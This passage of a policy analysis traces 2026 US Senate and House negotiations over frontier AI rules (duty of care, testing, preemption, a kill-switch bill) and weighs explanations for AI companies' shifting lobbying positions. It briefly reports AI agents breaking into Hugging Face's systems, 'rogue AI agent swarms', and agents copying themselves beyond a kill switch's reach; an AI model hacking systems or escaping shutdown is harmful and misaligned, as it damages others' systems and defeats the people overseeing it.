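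Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, and an error that large is enough to reverse the answer here. Nothing suggests that the senators meant to use Hand's formula, but any general standard of reasonableness would have the same problem. The bill could refer to published technical standards instead, which would give companies more certainty but make the rules slower to change. Altman had told senators in 2025 that he was nervous about the government setting standards too early, so a flexible duty might have suited him better than a list of tests.

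#### Proof, tests and the courts

The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Klobuchar said publicly that the bill would require developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models." This mandatory evaluation would be similar to what Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in S. 2938, but with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the Energy Department.

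The negotiators were also aiming to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters reported that they were still discussing how much power the government would have. The order of events would make a large difference to a company with a launch planned:

| | Government must first persuade a judge | Government acts first and the company sues |
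|---|---|---|
| During the case | The model can be released, unless the judge grants a temporary order | The release is blocked, unless the judge suspends the decision |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The public, if the model is dangerous | The company, if the model is safe |
| Role of the judge | Decides whether the evidence justifies a block | Reviews a decision that officials have already made |

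The House's FRONTIER Act is closer to the second arrangement, because an emergency order would take effect before any court reviewed the evidence. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), challenges would then go to the federal district court in Washington.

Either arrangement would be stricter than the disclosure Anthropic proposed in 2025 and the audits OpenAI was reported to support in 2026. It would still be less strict than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, because a developer could release a model unless officials objected.

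#### Preemption by type of risk

States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead displace state rules based on the duties they impose, such as reporting incidents.

Cruz wrote on X that he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats." A bill limited to those threats would not have covered agents breaking into computer systems, the kind of event that had alarmed Congress that summer. States might then have kept their own rules on cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would have gained less from such a law than from a broad one, since they would still have had to follow California's rules on everything else.

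### Hawley and Blumenthal, and Kennedy's kill switch

While the three senators negotiated, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938, which was almost a year old. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to the country's computer networks, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

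OpenAI was now asking for mandatory federal testing, which S. 2938 would provide. Lehane called for common testing but did not specify who would run the tests or whether developers would hand over their weights and training data. The bill would have the Energy Department run the tests and require developers to give it their weights and training data on request, without offering companies relief from state law in return.

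Hawley also told Altman that a Senate subcommittee would investigate the Hugging Face attack, and sent him 16 questions to answer by October 1. He called it "reckless" of the company to run the test that led to the attack, and used the same word for its alleged failure to respond properly.

On September 16 Senator Kennedy proposed a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company would control. Kennedy's request for plain-English reforms had prompted Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, but he now told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session after them.

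He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Paul feared an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in a program that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

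One senator was enough to stop the bill, so its failure doesn't show how many senators supported it. Paul objected partly to the drafting, and a clear definition of "advanced" would address much of that objection. A more basic limit is that a kill switch works only on computers the company controls, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Bernie Sanders planned to go much further with a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, according to a Semafor report cited by LaCasse.

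### Why the talks stalled

Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the main negotiations were at a standstill by September 29 and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and that the committee would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was frustrated.

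Disagreements had begun almost as soon as the talks became public. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold described a dispute over how far the legislation should go and reported that Maria Cantwell had raised her concerns on X on September 9. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the committee that would have to approve the bill, but Klobuchar was leading the negotiations for the Democrats. Thune and Cruz therefore needed to satisfy two Democrats who might want different things.

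The talks also had little time left. When Reuters described them on September 11, the House had only one more week in session before the election and the Senate about three. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the recess, and said that Congress should not "smother American innovation."

Trump was a larger obstacle. On September 14 he said existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." Republican senators could reasonably see little point in taking a politically difficult vote on preemption or government testing. Democrats may have wanted to wait because they had a good chance of gaining seats in November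 and then getting a stronger bill, though this is a guess about their motives.

On the available evidence, the senators' own disagreements, the short calendar and Trump's hostility are enough to explain the delay, without opposition from the companies. OpenAI lobbied publicly for a law and asked for testing, outside assessment and incident reporting. The industry's main associations had long asked for a single national standard, and the talks covered preemption. Reuters' sources included lobbyists, so at least some firms knew what the senators were discussing early enough to influence it. But Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, and Reuters' accounts of the talks mention no company that objected to the duty of care or to the power to block a release, though a company could have objected privately.

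### The 45-day bill and the White House accord

On September 29, Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. The bill would have required an evaluation and a waiting period. Whether it would also have required government approval depends on whether officials could have blocked the release after 45 days or only reported their findings.

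A developer planning a launch on June 1 would have had to provide its model by April 17. This is hard because companies often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The law therefore has to specify which changes restart the 45-day period. Launches would slip by months if every change did, but if none did, a company could submit a cautious version and sell a different one.

The wait was half the 90 days that the December 2024 Senate bill allowed for a first review, and about three times as long as the limited release of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had accepted that summer while CAISI ran more tests. Cruz's opposition was consistent with his attacks on prior approval since 2025. It shows that he wouldn't accept every form of government testing, even while negotiating over one.

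On the same day, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody could enforce it in court.

Of the five companies whose views on the FRONTIER Act's audits would matter most, all but Microsoft had thus accepted some kind of outside auditor in principle. The House bill provides for fines and published reports when an auditor finds something wrong, while a company that ignored an auditor under the accord would face only embarrassment if its conduct became known.

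Critics were already complaining about the secrecy of the administration's voluntary reviews of new models. In August the White House had shared an outline of its review framework with a handful of companies without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it, according to LaCasse. Without the details, outsiders couldn't judge whether the reviews were strict or whether a company that praised them had agreed to anything difficult.

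Signing the accord was consistent with OpenAI's call for a law. Lehane had written three weeks earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. But the accord gave Trump, who already saw no need for new legislation, another reason to say that Congress didn't need to act.

### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. Lau and colleagues give the results as at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

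The result changed who would control the bills more than it changed their chances of becoming law. Cruz would lose the power to set the Commerce Committee's agenda. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would probably succeed him, and her doubts about the autumn talks would then matter much more. In the House, Trahan's party would choose which bills reached the floor.

Trump would still be president, though, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto of a frontier AI bill. With everyone voting, that is 290 House members and 67 senators, so a united Democratic Party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some provisions, such as national security testing, might attract that many, but a federal law that let California set stricter rules probably would not.

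House Democrats were also arguing over which of them would write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI with members from several existing committees. Some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their authority. Separately, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can promote bills but can't approve them.

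Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for stricter powers. It published a plan that included mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Senate negotiators had discussed a similar authority in September. Leadership Now Project does not represent the AI developers, who would be subject to such orders.

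### Trahan's November revision

In September, Obernolte hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act when the House returned in November. He thought members could then combine the act with the package's other bills for a floor vote in December. By mid-November, his co-author was rewriting the act.

Trahan's November 19 outline would replace the bill's ban on new state duties with a federal minimum. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

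The July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents shows how a federal minimum would work. It would override a state law that allowed 15 days, as the failed Utah bill did, but a state could keep a 24-hour deadline. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for stolen weights, and the federal law covered a longer list of events, the state's law would be stricter on timing but narrower in scope. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and Broadband Breakfast asked who that would be. A company could comply by reporting everything within 24 hours, but it would have to keep checking what 50 legislatures had added.

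The revision would therefore take away much of what the original bill offered developers. For example, the July text would probably have let California keep its list of approved assessors under SB 813, which OpenAI had endorsed in September, but would have barred the state from newly requiring developers to hire one. The revision would probably allow that requirement.

The added rules on recursive self-improvement partly match what OpenAI had requested. Lehane wanted shared measures of progress towards it, and the revision would require developers to disclose such work and have it audited. An audit would be more intrusive than measurement because it could expose research that a company had not yet turned into a product. Without bill text, it was not yet clear what an auditor would see, how often, or whether the results would be public.

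OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta are not known to have taken a public position on the outline by early December. It was about two weeks old and had no legal wording, so they may have been waiting. CCIA, a trade association that represents some of them, gave a partial answer at the December 1 panel, where Matt Schruers argued for one consistent national standard. He also warned that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most, Keith reported.

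A federal floor would give the industry that consistency only if states chose not to exceed it. But the point about small businesses has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, whose lowest tier starts at 10²⁶ operations. Schruers' examples included online age checks and differing state definitions of AI products, which affect far more firms than the few that train frontier models. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, took a position between the two at the same event. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He planned to reintroduce his frontier bill in the coming session.

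## Why company positions moved: six explanations compared with the record

OpenAI changed its position twice. Altman asked for a revocable licence in May 2023, the company proposed a voluntary partnership in March 2025, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory rules without a licence. Microsoft had turned against preapproval by May 2025. Anthropic went from favoring a compulsory safety test to favoring disclosure, then returned to a compulsory test. Google opposed a new AI agency from the start. An explanation therefore has to account for the differences between companies as well as the retreat of 2025 and the later changes.

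### Support cost nothing while there was no bill

In May 2023 a company could praise licensing without risking a delay to any product, because Congress had no licensing bill to vote on. If OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing for that reason, we would expect them to have resisted detailed rules wherever those already existed, and to have become less supportive in Washington once a bill appeared.

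Europe was already writing detailed rules in its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. That was consistent with Altman's Senate testimony that GPT-4 shouldn't need a licence. OpenAI also tried to delay the EU's transparency requirements, which is harder to reconcile with his call in Washington for published test results.

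In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which was also a detailed bill. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), the company argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. In 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to require both third-party evaluations and incident reporting.

The dates in Washington fit this explanation less well. When Altman and Smith spoke against prior approval in May 2025, the December 2024 bill had been dead for four months and nobody had introduced another like it. OpenAI then became more supportive as the federal text became more detailed. By September 2026 the FRONTIER Act specified how many days a developer had to answer its assessor, and OpenAI backed the bill's audits. Licensing may have been popular in 2023 because supporting it committed companies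 to little, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI returned to supporting mandatory rules.

### Companies accept rules only if their rivals are bound

In a hypothetical industry with two equal developers, complying with a safety rule costs a firm 2, and a firm that has to comply alone loses a further 5 in business. Compliance also makes models safer, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both firms. The lower risk is worth 3 to each firm if both comply and 1.5 if only one does.

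| Invented rule | Lower shared risk | Compliance | Lost business | Release delays | Total for a firm that must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds one firm | +1.5 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Binds both firms | +3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Binds both firms and delays releases | +3 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

A firm would oppose the first rule and support the second, although its own safety duties are the same under both. It would oppose the third because the rule would delay sales, even though its competitor would have to wait too. A company can therefore sincerely want rules that bind its competitors and still oppose a universal bill. In this example, the universal rule is worth having only if delays cost less than 1.

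With these numbers, a promise between the two firms would also be fragile. If one firm complies and the other doesn't, the second gets the 1.5 without paying to comply, plus any business it takes from the first. That is more than the 1 it would get by complying, so each firm has a reason to break the promise and to want a law that stops the other from breaking it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model where one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular market. Minimum safety standards can leave both companies better off and make the technology safer, so the paper suggests that rational developers would "opt for regulation and even seek it out." But a weak standard that applies only to the second company can lead the first to cut its safety work, and the product may end up less safe than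 with no rule. The model supports the logic of mutual commitment, but its two companies share profits, so it doesn't show that rival laboratories behave this way.

A company could also want a universal rule to keep out new competitors. Critics of licensing suspected this motive in 2023, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) also considers it. If a rule drove a small firm out of a market of three, the other two might gain even if the rule made nobody safer.

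OpenAI's lobbying offers some support for this explanation. In the third quarter of 2026, the company sought antitrust protection for exchanging information with competitors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A firm might well ask for that if it wanted to take precautions, but not alone. However, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators before any competitor had agreed to do so, which a strict version of the theory would not predict.

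The largest developers took no known public position on S. 2938, which would have bound all of them. They may have expected costly delays, but this explanation is very hard to refute without an independent estimate of what a delay costs a company, because assuming a large enough cost can explain almost any position.

### They object to government approval but accept audits

A company could prefer auditors to officials on principle. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies might capture a central regulator, and that other groups could also threaten its independence, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes advanced AI might reduce. A developer that accepted this argument could welcome a technical audit and still fear an agency that could keep its product off the market.

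Much of the record since 2025 fits a preference for testing and review over prior approval. Altman and Smith spoke against prior approval while supporting voluntary outside tests or federal reviews, and OpenAI later backed the FRONTIER Act's audits. But this preference can't explain why the two men first changed position, because both had asked in 2023 for the kind of approval they later opposed.

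A 2026 proposal before the Massachusetts senate was a harder test. It would make AI developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reported on September 3 that Anthropic supported the proposal and that OpenAI and Google opposed it. Six days later, OpenAI asked Congress to require independent assessments.

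OpenAI may have thought three assessments a year were too many, but the FRONTIER Act would subject it to continuing assessment. It also didn't oppose every state audit requirement, since Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing the Illinois law, which requires an audit. OpenAI's view of an audit seems to depend partly on which government requires it and what other governments already require. A simple preference for auditors over officials doesn't explain that.

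### A new president and competition with China

If politics caused the change, company requests should have shifted after Trump took office in January 2025, and they did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies asking for "regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation" and argues that they tied domestic rules directly to rivalry with China. That fits OpenAI's March 2025 plan well, but Anthropic's less well. Anthropic also warned about American technological leadership, but while discussing AI's energy needs, and it asked for more federal testing. Both companies faced the same president and the same Chinese competitors, so politics can't fully explain what each wanted.

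Neither Altman nor Smith cited the change of president when explaining their positions in May 2025, though an executive testifying before a Republican-led committee would have had little to gain from doing so. Altman said he had come to worry more about policy going too far. Smith said he feared slower innovation, but preapproval would have slowed it just as much in 2023, when he supported licensing.

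Trump still opposed mandatory rules when OpenAI called for them in September 2026, so his presidency alone can't explain the call. But his administration had already shown that it would restrict models without a new law. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the administration's June export controls took Anthropic's models offline, and the government delayed OpenAI's own launch. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed federal rules on releasing new models among the industry's main lobbying concerns that summer.

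In early 2025, a company that avoided a federal statute could expect to launch when it liked. By mid-2026, it might instead face a sudden order from an official. A law with deadlines and hearings could then appeal to a company even if its views on regulation had not changed. This version of the political explanation fits 2026 much better, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

### Preemption is the price of support

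In late 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption of state law in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* called this a terrible idea and suggested a smaller trade, in which Congress would require transparency and perhaps testing, and would preempt state law only on those issues. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, came close to the smaller trade.

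Companies whose support depended on preemption should have welcomed the bill. In the invented example, a universal rule with delays leaves a company with a loss of 2, which relief from state law worth 2.5 would turn into a gain of 0.5. Yet none of the largest developers is known to have endorsed the bill in full. They may have thought its duties would hurt them more than the relief would help, or hoped that Congress would override more state laws.

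Other evidence does suggest that companies wanted to avoid differing state rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported in April that they had asked for one federal transparency rule in place of several state ones. According to Terms.Law, OpenAI also pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to match California's frontier AI law instead of exceeding it. If every state copied the same law, OpenAI could have a common standard without a federal law.

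That makes uniformity a better guess than preemption as OpenAI's aim, and it would explain the company's opposition in Massachusetts. Neither aim easily explains its support for the Illinois bill, whose audit requirement went beyond California's SB 53, or for the California bills it endorsed in September 2026, which added new state rules. This explanation fits Anthropic worst, because the company opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws and backed a series of state measures that each went further than the last.

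### The incidents of 2026 changed minds

OpenAI's own account comes closest to this explanation. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that "a new chapter in AI capabilities" required a new chapter in policy. LaCasse notes that Lehane was prepared to build global standards even if they slowed progress in model capabilities. Lehane's proposal that developers notify any organization that their models had broken into matches what happened at Hugging Face.

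But OpenAI had already accepted one legal audit requirement by supporting the Illinois law. Terms.Law reported that support on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The incidents may have led the company to ask Congress for similar duties and to add the notification rule, but they can't have been the reason it first accepted an audit requirement.

If the events alone explained OpenAI's change of position, other developers should have changed theirs too. But Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluators several weeks after the attack, and Microsoft is not known to have changed its position on federal approval. OpenAI had a reason to move that Google and Microsoft lacked, since its own agents had carried out the attack and a Senate subcommittee was preparing to investigate. OpenAI might have become more worried about its models, about what Congress would do if the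 company said nothing, or both.

### What the lobbying reports show

Federal lobbying reports show what a company lobbied on, but not necessarily which side it took. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page on one of OpenAI's early lobbying contracts, lists S. 3312 and three other bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing outline is not on the list, but it never became a bill.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after senators introduced S. 2938. The company's own lobbying cost $890,000. The report lists subjects such as cybersecurity and copyright but names no bills, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied on S. 2938. Any outside firms OpenAI hired would have filed separately.

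Anthropic gave more detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists several bills, and its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists a dozen by number. One is the GUARD Act, another bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, on chatbots and children. Neither report lists S. 2938, so Anthropic probably didn't treat it as a priority. Its lobbyists could still have discussed S. 2938 or the Great American AI Act draft under a broad heading for AI legislation, regulations and standards.

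The lobbying reports for July to September were the first that could have mentioned the FRONTIER Act. Infobae's account of them doesn't mention the bill, but it covers only some of the topics each company listed. OpenAI did report lobbying on frameworks for safety oversight and on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models. This suggests that it backed its public call for rules with some lobbying, though the topics alone don't show what it asked for.

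Spending totals are easier to misread. Anthropic spent $2.11 million that quarter and had supported the stricter laws in several states, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money was on the side of no regulation. OpenAI spent $1.53 million, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million, more than both combined. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists as working on AI, so the developers' own spending is only part of the pressure on Congress.

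Companies can shape rules without opposing them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, badly aimed rules or none, and fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies exert it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the companies for it. When Kennedy asked for a list of tests in 2023, Altman answered with OpenAI's own process, which shows how a company's existing practice can become the starting point for a law.

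### Campaign money from executives and from companies

Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The donation was personal, and OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though the company's policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that in September 2026, the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. The account doesn't give his reason.

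Leading the Future's spending is good evidence that its donors wanted a single national standard. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliate of the group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal rule that would override state laws. The group also spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

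But it also supported a candidate who wanted federal duties on developers. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that it backed Obernolte in his June 2 primary. Two days after that vote, he and Trahan published a draft that combined preemption with mandatory audits. The group may have liked only the preemption, and its choices don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's policy.

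Anthropic gave company money to the other side. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour more oversight of AI, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic had barred the group from using its initial $20 million gift to influence federal elections. That money could pay for public education on AI policy but not for ads supporting a candidate for Congress. It is unclear whether Anthropic put the same condition on later gifts. NDTV Profit also names Amodei as a personal funder of the network but gives no amount.

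Anthropic has a separate political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year. Meta, by contrast, put corporate money into state races, giving $20 million to a California group and $45 million to a national one, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

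Anthropic's donations make it hard to argue that its support for regulation costs it nothing, but they don't rule out self-interest. A company that already has strict safety procedures might gain from a law that makes its competitors adopt them.

### Explanations the record cannot separate

Senators introduced the December 2024 bill 32 days before Trump took office, and the companies made their new requests in March 2025. The companies may have changed position because approval before release had become a real legislative proposal, or because the new administration didn't want it. The bill had lapsed by March, which favours the second explanation, but the companies could reasonably have expected its sponsors to reintroduce it.

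It is also hard to tell whether companies disliked government approval itself or the delay, since the approval systems under discussion would have involved both. Companies' responses might separate the two motives if a bill gave officials a veto but only ten days to use it, or required a three-month audit before release but gave nobody a veto. Companies have not had to respond publicly to either kind of bill.

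The incidents of July 2026 came a few weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models and while Democrats had a good chance of winning seats in November. OpenAI might have called for a law because the attack had changed its view of the danger, because it wanted protection from improvised orders, or because it expected a harsher law from the next Congress. It's not clear from OpenAI's public statements which reason mattered most, though its internal discussions might show this.

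The record also doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept federal audits if states could still set stricter rules, but its response to Trahan's November outline might. If OpenAI backs the audits in that version, its support did not depend on preemption. If it opposes them, its reason will matter, since it could be objecting to the states' powers or to the added audits of recursive self-improvement.
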